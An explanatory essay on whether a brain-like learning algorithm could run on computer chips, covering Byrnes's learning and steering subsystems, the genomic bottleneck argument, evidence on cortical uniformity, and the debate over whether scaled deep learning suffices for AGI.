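# Running brain-like learning algorithms on computer chips: whether it can be done, how soon, and what would follow

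## What a brain-like learning algorithm is

A brain-like learning algorithm is software that learns by the same principles as the human brain and is capable for the same reasons. Nobody has written one yet. The idea attracts interest because of what people have done with their brains. Humans talk, prove theorems, run companies and have been to the moon, though evolution gave them no specific instinct for moon travel as it gave birds one for building nests. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has given the fullest argument that programmers will eventually reproduce whatever in the brain makes these achievements possible. In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he compares the result to "inviting a new intelligent species onto our planet".

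### One procedure, two machines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* defines an algorithm as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem. In school addition, for example, you add the rightmost column, carry a digit if the sum exceeds nine, then move one column left and repeat. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) observed that a child who adds this way may be running the same algorithm as a supermarket cash register, even though the child uses nerve cells and the register uses wires and transistors. Marr also described a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It played tic-tac-toe by the same unbeatable method that other people had programmed into ordinary computers.

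Marr concluded that fully understanding an information-processing device requires three levels of description. The top level, computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Four conditions together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, splitting them into two piles doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level, representation and algorithm, covers how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes with them. Roman numerals would work, but they make multiplication difficult. The bottom level, hardware implementation, covers the physical parts.

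A choice at one level only loosely constrains the choices at the others. Marr noted that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because nerve fibers grow individually and in three dimensions. The conventional computers of his day had about as many connections as switching elements. A method that suits the brain's wiring might therefore run badly on a chip.

Philosophers still argue about whether this scheme applies to minds. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes an account on which neurons and silicon chips can perform the same computation if their parts have the right functional organisation. It also describes critics who reject the whole approach because they think a mind depends on a living body and its metabolism.

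### Neurons, cortex and the regions beneath

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from many other neurons. When the combined input is strong enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other cells. The spike makes those cells more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths. Neuroscientists usually assume that the brain stores what it learns in them, though this is not settled.

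The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, central to perception, language and planning. It works closely with the striatum, which lies beneath it and helps select actions, and with the cerebellum at the back of the head, which helps make movement skilful. The hypothalamus and the brainstem lie deeper in the brain. They regulate breathing and body temperature, and supply drives such as hunger and thirst.

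*Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering* (Byrnes, 2026) divides these regions by function. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum, with some smaller regions, form a "learning subsystem" that takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. A "steering subsystem", made up mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and sends the learning regions signals about what is good and bad. In this view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may run rather similar learning algorithms and end up with different skills largely because the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social standing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents the scheme as a synthesis of existing neuroscience, and its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain.

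Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, have since tied the same division to cell counts. They use recent atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by the genes they use. The deep regions have the greatest variety of cell types, while the cortex and cerebellum, which hold far more neurons, mostly repeat a small set of types. Chen and Macosko propose that the learning regions grow by copying a general-purpose module, whereas the deep regions need a special circuit for each job. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit that activates dozens of head muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing.

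They also describe the steering subsystem as the animal's reward function, the rule that gives a learner a score for how good or bad each outcome is. In the chess program AlphaZero, the rule is just plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. An animal's rule is long and complicated. In rodents, for example, stimulating particular groups of cells deep in the brain can bring on thirst, itch or nausea. The atlases support the contrast in cell types fairly directly. The idea that this contrast reflects two kinds of algorithm is an interpretation, since a count of cell types does not show what the cells compute.

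### The method and what it has learned

An engineer knows many things a newborn doesn't, such as what a bending moment is and which suppliers deliver late. But the rules by which experience changes the engineer's brain are broadly the same as they were at birth. Someone writing a brain-like learning algorithm would need those rules but wouldn't have to program in the engineer's knowledge, which the software could learn.

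Byrnes (2026), in *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain*, defends a strong version of this. A system learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful than chance and become useful only through experience. A blank flash drive qualifies, because it holds nothing useful until somebody writes to it. Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum qualify too, though he doesn't consider them blank slates, because the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each area learns. Some of those settings change as a child grows, so the brain shares a learning method with engineered systems but not all of their settings.

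Evidence from infants somewhat supports Byrnes's view. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He also admits that such evidence is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb. Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby belong to a rival tradition, which holds that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. If they are right, the genome specifies some of the cortex's content, and a programmer would have to copy more than a learning rule.

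### How today's systems learn

Deep learning also separates the method of learning from what is learned. An artificial neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which play a role loosely like that of synapse strengths. Its units sit in layers ("deep" means many layers), and each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by its weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Engineers begin with random weights, so the first outputs are meaningless. They feed in an example, such as a photograph of a dog, and measure how far the output is from the right answer. For every weight, the training program then works out the slope of the error, which is how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. It subtracts a small multiple of the slope from the weight and moves on to the next example. After enough repetitions, the network recognises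 dogs. The updating program is short, and the information about dogs is stored in the weights, which training set without anyone writing them by hand.

A large language model, or LLM, is a deep network that is first trained to predict text. The training program shows it a passage from an enormous collection, has it assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and adjusts the weights to make the one that came next in the passage more probable. This is imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. Developers then train the network further on example answers, people's ratings of its replies, and mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result and reward successful attempts. Much of the model's skill at long reasoning and using tools comes from these later stages. Byrnes (2026) argues in *New Version of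 “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that the abilities of LLMs still come overwhelmingly from imitation, and much of his disagreement with his critics stems from that judgement.

### Byrnes's definition

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and definitions of it vary. Byrnes uses it to mean an algorithm that can figure things out and get things done, using language, science and technology, roughly as well as most adults and groups of adults can, and as toddlers and chimpanzees can't. He doesn't count the LLMs of early 2026 as AGI. His example of something they couldn't do is found a company and grow it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention. Few individual people could do this either, though groups of people do.

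Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the human brain's. Byrnes uses the term whether researchers copy those principles from neuroscience or discover them independently. He doesn't expect the software to include every part of the brain. Some people born without a cerebellum hold down jobs and live independently, and some people who have never had a sense of smell are highly intelligent, so a programmer could probably leave out the cerebellum and the parts that process smell. The code also need not simulate spikes or be conscious.

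When a reader asked how to recognise such an algorithm, Byrnes answered that the biggest single thing is probably whether it does actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards which actions to take. It is model-based if the learner also works out how its world behaves and plans by predicting outcomes. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given situation.

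Take a small child who wants a biscuit from a high shelf. The actor comes up with pushing a chair to the counter. The world-model predicts the outcome, a child within reach of biscuits, and the critic gives that prospect a high value, so the child pushes the chair. The critic also has to learn from what happens next. A standard rule, temporal-difference learning, computes an error at each step (leaving aside a discount for delay):

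error = reward just received + value of the new situation − value of the old one

Suppose the critic valued standing on the floor at 4. The child is now on the chair but has eaten nothing, and the critic values this position at 7. The error is 0 + 7 − 4 = 3, so the critic raises its estimate for the floor by some fraction of 3. In *Big Picture of Motivation*, another post in the series, Byrnes bases his account of human decisions on an actor and a long-term predictor that is closely related to this rule.

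The test is loose, as Byrnes says himself, because a great many different algorithms fit the description. An algorithm can pass it without being intelligent. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, passes because it learns a model of its game and plans with it, but it is nowhere near being able to found a company. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety Series Just Finished*, the note that closed the first version of the series, Byrnes wrote that brain-like AGI would differ from every known algorithm but share much with the family of algorithms that pass the test, in ways that matter for safety.

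A brain-like AGI could learn as people do without wanting anything that people want. Its source code would have a slot for the reward function, and its programmers could put anything there, including a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

### What it is not

Whole brain emulation means simulating one particular brain from a scan of its cells and connections. The simulation would include that person's memories as well as the brain's learning method, and its builders would not need to know why it works. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI long before anyone can do this. He thinks building brain-like AGI requires only the kind of understanding an engineer needs to train an image-recognising network, which is far less than fully understanding the brain.

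A neuromorphic chip is hardware that, like the brain, stores information where it computes and often signals in spikes. It belongs to Marr's bottom level, and an engineer could use one to run a program that works nothing like a brain. Whether a brain-like algorithm would need such a chip is a separate question. Engineers also use terms that have a history in the study of brains and minds, such as "neural networks" and "attention", but these terms do not show that a program works as a brain does. An algorithm could count as brain-like even if neither its name nor its origins involve neuroscience.

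Byrnes sorts possible AGI designs into brain-like, "prosaic" (similar to today's most impressive deep networks) and other, and he puts the chance of a sufficiently brain-like design well above 50%. He compares forecasting AGI to guessing in 1870 what human flight would look like. "Like birds", "like the best airships" and "like neither" were all reasonable guesses, and all proved partly right. The Wright brothers studied large soaring birds closely but left out the flapping, took propellers from airships, and invented a good deal themselves. AGI could easily be as mixed. If deep networks turn out to lack something, Byrnes expects somebody to add a component that supplies it, and it may then be debatable whether the result still counts as deep learning.

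### The three positions

Byrnes and those who agree with him think the brain gets its abilities from a learning method that LLMs lack and that people will eventually write as software. A second camp thinks today's deep learning can reach the same abilities with more scale and ordinary improvements. A third thinks machines will not match the brain soon, or will never match it, either because the brain is too complicated to work out or because intelligence needs a living body.

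The camps disagree about what hardware is needed, whether brains really learn in a way that machines do not, how much a working version would change the world, whether that change would be sudden, and how and when it would come. Members of the same camp can also differ on these questions. Someone can think that ordinary chips are sufficient and still expect the search for the method to take a century.

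## The case that the brain's learning method is simple enough to find

Human brains already do everything that AGI, in Byrnes's sense, would have to do. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the cortex an existence proof. If LLMs never manage to found and run a company by themselves, he reasons, then LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm for the job, because people do found companies and so some algorithm can. It takes several more steps to reach the prediction that programmers will one day write that algorithm. Laid out in order, the argument has four premises:

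1. Brains are physical systems, and they are intelligent because of what they compute.
2. Human intelligence comes mostly from learning during life.
3. The learning method is compact. A description of it, leaving out everything it goes on to learn, would be short enough for people to understand and write as code.
4. When many capable people search for a compact method, somebody eventually finds it.

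Byrnes and the people who expect deep learning to reach AGI both accept premise 1, though philosophers who tie minds to living bodies reject it. The argument depends most on premise 3, compactness. If the brain relied on a hundred thousand unrelated tricks, brains would still prove that intelligence is possible, but they would give little reason to expect anyone to write it as software in the next century or two.

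The support for premise 2 comes mainly from history. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets with what Byrnes calls "our one brain design", although none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. People also get much better at controlling an unfamiliar remote-operated robot within a few hours, which is too fast for evolution to explain. This is good evidence that people learn the content of modern skills, but it doesn't show how much built-in structure their learning relies on, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

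Byrnes argues that the brain's learning method is compact partly because of what it has to achieve. In *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain*, he writes that a general learner has to draw on regularities that hold almost everywhere: patterns tend to recur, they are often confined to one place and time, and things are often made of other things. He can see how a method built on such principles might eventually invent quantum mechanics, but not how a collection of special-purpose tricks could, since nothing in our ancestors' surroundings resembled quantum mechanics. This argument relies on what one person can imagine, and a general learner could still have many parts. Byrnes accepts that the large-scale wiring and the settings may be complicated. One 2016 map divides the cortex into 180 distinguishable areas. But he thinks engineers could copy much of this complexity from published neuroscience,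 and that some of it is dispensable, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

### What fits in a genome

The other argument for compactness is a calculation. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries at most 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.75 gigabytes

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the genome's capacity with the brain's wiring. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, took the brain to have about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, which makes 100 trillion synapses. To specify one synapse, you have to say which of the 100 billion neurons it leads to. Each bit halves the list of candidates, and it takes about 37 halvings to get down to one:

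10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460,000 gigabytes

That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all the DNA described wiring. The genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Zador's total leaves out the strength of each synapse, which would take a few more bits per synapse. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), which considers only the cortex, puts the shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude.

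A genome can hold the full wiring list of a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Identifying one neuron among 302 takes between 8 and 9 bits, so listing the target of every synapse takes about 60,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes. The worm's genome has room for that, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about ten times larger than the worm's.

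Human genes must therefore supply rules for wiring, which can be far shorter than a description of the wiring they produce. A simple example from Zador is "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which would wire up a brain of any size. Another is "given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible". That instruction is short, but following it produces a complicated network full of knowledge about Go. A learning method is a rule of this kind, which is why Byrnes finds the small genome encouraging.

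The calculation only sets an upper limit, though, and that limit is fairly high. Printed as plain text, 0.75 gigabytes would fill about 250,000 pages. For the learning method to be simple enough for a research group to work out, most of the genome has to be doing other things. Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that it is, because much of the DNA concerns metabolism and the other organs, and most of the brain's share is for the machinery of neurons and synapses. He adds that evolution finds short solutions much more easily than long ones, but admits that he can't put numbers on this. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that even if the code is short, we may not be able to read it.

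### Zador's opposite conclusion

Zador himself thinks that most animal behaviour comes from evolution rather than clever learning. In his view, the behaviour evolved over hundreds of millions of years and is encoded in the genome as brain-wiring rules, which must be compact because the genome's capacity is limited. He calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by a mother of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

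Zador also gives a reason to expect this. If two species perform equally well as adults, but one is born at 98% of its adult performance while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning, the first will outcompete the second because more of its members survive the month and they breed sooner. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where this year's fruit is. Zador concludes that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and childhood combined, and that a search for the learning rule that children use would miss much of what makes them capable.

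His laboratory and Alexei Koulakov's later tested the idea on artificial networks. In the 2024 version of their paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, they compressed the weights of standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any further training, networks rebuilt from the compressed description could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. On the harder test problems, they also adapted better to new tasks. The experiment shows that a small description can contain a good deal of ready-made skill, which weakens any argument that little knowledge is innate simply because the genome is small. It doesn't show that the cortex works this way.

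Zador partly agrees with Byrnes, however. He thinks that rules that fit through the bottleneck will tend to be general, and he suggests that the human genome's small size may be an advantage (the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times larger). He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. He also expects that a machine would need a brain's design principles to do what people do. If he is right, a programmer would have to find the wiring rules as well as the learning rule, but together they would still fit in less than a gigabyte.

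Byrnes answers that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. In Byrnes's view, the brainstem and hypothalamus supply innate behaviour while the cortex learns. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects incoming birds and connects directly to another that makes them run. So walking colts and burrowing mice may not be a problem for him. Zador's examples that involve the cortex are harder for him to explain. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and people have a particular cortical area for recognising faces. Byrnes would have to attribute the monkeys' preference to the brainstem, which has its own visual circuits, and explain the area's consistent location by how the cortex is connected.

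A commenter on Byrnes's post raised another case. If experimenters keep an animal's eyelids closed from birth, neurons in its visual cortex still respond selectively to edges at particular angles. Byrnes's possible explanation is that the cortex learns from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open. The commenter agreed that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex considerably. Because learning may already be under way before birth, it is hard to design an experiment that cleanly separates the two views.

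### How much of the brain learns from scratch

In the first version of his series, Byrnes estimated that 96% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He got the number by adding up the volumes of the regions he judged to learn this way. The cortex and striatum, including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10%. The original total also included the thalamus, which passes signals to and within the cortex, and the pallidum, a set of structures near the striatum.

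In July 2024 he removed the pallidum and the thalamus, because parts of the pallidum now seemed to him like an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, and because the thalamus does other jobs besides helping the cortex learn. He revised the figure to "more than 90%".

Neither number measures learning. Byrnes looked up the sizes of regions he had already classified on other grounds, so anyone who rejects his view of the cortex will also reject most of the 90%. Volume is also an odd unit here, because the cerebellum takes up a tenth of the brain but contains more than half its neurons. The small remainder may account for a large share of the genetic instructions, since Chen and Macosko found the greatest variety of cell types in the deep regions. That would support Byrnes's case, because it would leave less of the genome for the parts that learn.

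Byrnes has a more specific reason for thinking that evolution could not have preloaded some of these regions. The cerebellum has about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation, because similar inputs produce quite different outputs. The mixing seems to be random at the finest scale. The genome is too small to specify the connections of 50 billion cells, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of their equivalent cells. If each animal gets its own random mixture, no inherited circuit further along could make use of it, so the cells that receive the mixture have to learn what it means.

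Granule cells also occur in the hippocampus and in layer 4 of many cortical areas, so Byrnes extends the argument to the cortex. The same commenter thought it fails there because neighbouring cells in a sensory area have similar properties, so even random wiring among them would deliver a fairly predictable signal. The commenter also objected that the connections from layer 4 to the layers above it are selective anyway. That leaves the argument strongest for the cerebellum, which Byrnes thinks AGI could do without.

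### One design or many

The cortex could learn from scratch without its learning method being compact. As Byrnes points out, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still be learning from scratch. The method is compact only if the algorithms in different places have a lot in common.

Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in the 1970s that the columns that make up the cortex all have essentially the same internal circuit, whether they handle vision, hearing, language or movement. Subutai Ahmad, whose company Numenta builds its theory of intelligence on this idea, says in Burger, Ahmad and Fusi's podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* that there are roughly 100,000 columns of about 50,000 neurons each. He stresses that the circuit is complex. Byrnes speaks of 100 million repeating units, presumably because his units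 are much smaller.

If the circuit is the same everywhere, the differences between seeing and speaking must come largely from what each area receives and what it has learned. Deep learning offers a precedent, since engineers train the same type of network to produce text, images, music or robot movements. Byrnes also notes that the older three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered kind. He would expect that if both ran one algorithm with different settings, because two unrelated algorithms would be unlikely to have a series of useful intermediates between them.

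Experimenters have tested the idea by sending signals from the eye to the auditory cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which Mriganka Sur developed in newborn ferrets. The surgeons destroy part of a midbrain region where fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which relays their signals to the auditory cortex. According to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to light. Some responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle or movement in a particular direction, as neurons in the visual cortex do. However, the auditory thalamus kept its normal arrangement of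 cells.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the ferrets could use their rewired auditory cortex to see. The researchers trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, and destroyed the normal visual relay in the thalamus so that the animals depended mainly on the rewired route. The ferrets still identified lights as lights, but lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. Cannell summarizes the ferret work as showing that "auditory cortex can become visual cortex". *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) disputes that sort of reading. Detecting a light is much simpler than judging the angle of an edge, and an area could do it with a generic ability to notice signals. Some neurons in the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets also respond to light, according to *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009). The rewired ferrets therefore show that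 a newborn's cortex is flexible, but not that any patch of it can learn anything.

Cats born deaf provide a comparison without rewiring surgery. They locate things at the far edge of their vision better than hearing cats do. *Visually evoked potentials (VEPs) across the visual field* (2023) recounts that when researchers switched off one area of the auditory cortex, the deaf cats' performance fell to the level of hearing cats.

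The human evidence comes largely from studies of Braille reading. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reviews experiments that briefly disturbed the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic coil held against the head. People who had been blind from an early age became worse at identifying Braille characters and, in other experiments, at locating sounds and remembering words. Sighted people's scores did not change. The review also describes a blind woman, an expert Braille reader, who could no longer read Braille at all after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. In these people, the visual cortex seems to have been necessary for processing touch.

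The change can also happen quickly. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* (2008), sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days. On the fifth day, stimulating the visual cortex made them worse at telling Braille characters apart, but it had no such effect on volunteers without blindfolds. A day after the blindfolds came off, the effect was gone, although the volunteers kept their new Braille skill. In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* (2016), sighted adults learned Braille. Their visual cortex, including an area that handles printed words, became more active when they read by touch, and disrupting that area lowered their accuracy.

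Five days is very little time to grow long new connections, so signals from touch probably already had a path to the visual cortex. That makes the result weaker evidence of a universal learner. The area may process shape, whether the information comes from sight or touch. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, studied a contrary case, a person known as S who has very poor sight and reads both enlarged print and Braille. Parts of S's visual cortex responded to Braille, but disrupting them did not affect S's ability to tell the characters apart. Activity in a brain scan is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the stimulation and stroke cases are stronger evidence.

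### The case for many circuits

Cortical areas also differ visibly under a microscope. The number of layers ranges from three to more than six, and layer thickness and neuron shape vary too. The motor cortex largely lacks layer 4, which is prominent in sensory areas. Areas are wired to each other and to the rest of the brain in systematic patterns, and they are in much the same places in different people. Even Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta and probably the best-known advocate of a common cortical algorithm, says that the areas vary and that the question is how much they share.

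Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, think the shared part is smaller than Mountcastle's followers suppose. They note that forty years of work had produced no agreement on what the single repeated computation is. They also see little evidence that a uniform design could account for what the cortex does in simple mammals, let alone for language. They propose instead that the brain reuses a set of distinct building blocks in different combinations. Sensory areas might be rich in circuits for recognising patterns built out of smaller patterns. The front of the brain might have circuits for holding items in working memory and for variable binding, which means keeping track of which item fills which role (who gave the book, and who received it). Motor areas might specialise in ordering actions and in converting between coordinates,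 such as turning the place where the eye sees a cup into the place where the hand must go.

Byrnes would call many of these differences settings or large-scale wiring. He feels strongly that a researcher who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all the others. Nobody yet understands one area well enough to check this. But the two positions differ less than they seem to, because people could still work through a few dozen reusable circuits, though it would take longer than working out one. The claim that the learning method is compact would fail only if there were many thousands of circuits.

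A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* reached a similar picture by considering evolution, which works in small steps and keeps those that help. The brain's method should therefore consist of perhaps twenty innovations, each useful on its own. The genome would easily have room for them. The commenter allowed that one might provide most of the benefit. Another reader suggested that rats may already have all the fundamental ones, and that later changes mostly involved size, blood supply and the like. The evidence fits a method with several parts at least as well as it fits one with a single key idea.

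### Why nobody has found it yet

If a compact method for general intelligence existed, it would be worth a fortune, so one might expect somebody to have found it already. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for arguing that technology usually advances without sudden leaps. Byrnes concedes that history supports Christiano, since breakthroughs in technologies that promise extreme profits rarely arrive many years after they become possible.

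But there are exceptions. People travelled with suitcases for a long time before anyone put wheels on them. Bitcoin could have appeared earlier than it did, and so could the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, which moved more of the wood to where players hit the ball. Researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. Byrnes's 2025 example of a hard open problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's AI in November 2026.

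The suitcase and the bat are poor comparisons because hardly anyone was looking for those improvements, whereas Byrnes himself says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. Dozens of theories about what its six or so layers do contradict each other and have produced only toy simulations. He says a correct and complete theory could be turned into a program that sees, talks and runs a business. Pearl's case is closer, because capable people were working on the problem and still missed something that looks simple afterwards. Byrnes's other example, the nuclear chain reaction, depended on advances in physics, and brain-like AGI may likewise depend on some understanding that nobody has yet.

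His strongest reply is that brains do learn, so there is a method to find, however long the search has failed. This answers anyone who doubts that a better learning method exists. It is less effective against someone who thinks the method is complicated, because that person would expect decades of failure. But the failure may be weak evidence either way, because until recently few researchers could afford experiments with anything like the computing power that a brain might need.

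Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different point in reply to Byrnes. He thinks a guide of about 30 pages could cover much of what matters in a modern LLM, yet working that out took many years of research, so even a short method can take a long time to find. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than an LLM, even counting only the parts that matter for AGI. Premise 4, that somebody eventually finds a compact method, could still be true, but it doesn't specify whether that would take ten years or a hundred.

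People may also have already found most of the brain's learning method. Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, as writing that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader added that real neurons are such strange devices that we might not recognise a familiar algorithm if the cortex were running one. Several quite different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, and the reader took this as a sign that progress comes mainly from scale. Someone else replied that if all these designs reach the same performance limit, the cause may be the whole approach.

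## The case that today's deep learning already leads there

People who expect deep learning to reach AGI make two arguments. Some think deep networks already resemble the brain in the respects that matter, so researchers have already found most of the brain's method. Others expect LLMs to match the brain's abilities whether or not they resemble brains. Byrnes rejects both arguments, but the progress of LLMs since he gave his reasons in 2025 has made parts of his position harder to defend.

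### Networks that resemble brains

Jacob Cannell made the first kind of case in 2015, before today's kind of LLM existed. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defines a universal learning machine as one that starts with a rough structure that favours some guesses about the world over others, a rule for scoring outcomes, and a general method for improving itself by that score. Everything else begins as noise, so the machine learns from scratch in Byrnes's sense. Cannell thinks the brain is such a machine with a small library of innate circuits added. In his account, the cortex acts like a set of general-purpose processors, and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, learn to control it by routing information between areas.

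Part of Cannell's evidence comes from people who have acquired new senses. Some blind people find their way by making clicking sounds and listening to the echoes, and a 2011 brain-scanning study found that they process the echoes mainly in what is normally visual cortex. They have to learn every part of this skill, including the precise timing between the muscles that make the click and the brain areas that interpret the echo. He infers that the brain can adjust widely separated circuits towards a single goal, as happens when engineers train a deep network. But the brain could do this with a quite different learning rule.

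Cannell's other evidence was deep learning. By 2015 it was the leading method for recognising images and speech, and it had learned to play Atari games. He concluded that combining simple structures with general learning was a path to AGI, and "perhaps the only viable path". That forecast has held up well, since LLMs have extended the same approach to language, programming and mathematics. However, the success of general learning in machines is only indirect evidence about brains.

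Training a deep network involves working backwards through its layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and Cannell acknowledged that neuroscientists had no agreed account of how neurons could do anything equivalent. He also noted that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when they learn from suitable sensory data, and he took this as support for the idea that the cortex runs a single algorithm. But if many algorithms produce the same features, finding those features in a network doesn't show which algorithm the cortex runs.

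Studies that use networks to predict brain activity face the same problem. In a typical study, researchers give the same sentences to an LLM and to people in a brain scanner. For each point in the brain, they find the weighted sum of the network's internal activity that best matches the recording. They then test those weights on sentences they had held back. The score is the agreement between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the best agreement that the noise in the recordings allows. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings this way. The best models came close to the maximum score on some of the recordings, and models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better.

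Yet networks with random, untrained weights also scored surprisingly well. An untrained network can't complete a sentence, so a good match doesn't show that a network has the abilities of the brain it matches. The recordings also come from people using language they already know, so they provide little evidence about how those people learned it, which is what the dispute is about.

The resemblance could still be real. *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) quotes Chandra Sripada's suggestion that LLMs and people may converge on some of the same principles of intelligent thought. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* who had worked on models of the basal ganglia thought the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same job of building a huge predictive model of the world. If so, LLMs may mainly lack a counterpart to the regions beneath the cortex, and AGI might be an LLM with some extra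 parts attached. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks LLMs mainly lack the cortex's own algorithm.

### Another path to the same abilities

The second argument rests on the record of scaling, which means training larger networks with more data and computing power. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Some prominent researchers still expect it to fall short. Before he left Meta, Yann LeCun said that scaling LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", this time with big computers.

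In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that such doubts matter less than they seem to, even if correct. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s and many-layered ones from 1967. Modern deep learning followed around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. All of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor. Alexander asks how far back the ancestor that LLMs share with AGI would be.

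He doesn't think it would be very far. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning without being an LLM. Gary Marcus, another well-known sceptic, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Even if they are right, a new approach would reuse much of what engineers have already built.

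Alexander adds that new designs have usually caught on when an older one could no longer turn more computing power into better results. While LLMs keep improving, the leading companies have little reason to risk replacing them. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try existing proposals. The new approach would then continue from where LLMs stopped, at about the same rate, and the companies could scale it up quickly because they would already own the computers. On this view, the trend in LLMs is a useful forecast even if LLMs never become AGI, and needing a new approach would not necessarily mean a long wait.

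The family tree is weaker evidence that the algorithms will perform similarly than that they will share parts. Byrnes stresses how little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet only humans invented rockets. He also notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that different network designs already improve at different rates as computing power increases. He therefore sees no reason for a very different algorithm to follow its predecessor's scaling curve, and he expects it to do far more with far less computing power. Alexander's prediction is more likely to hold for a new component added to an LLM than for the kind of replacement Byrnes has in mind.

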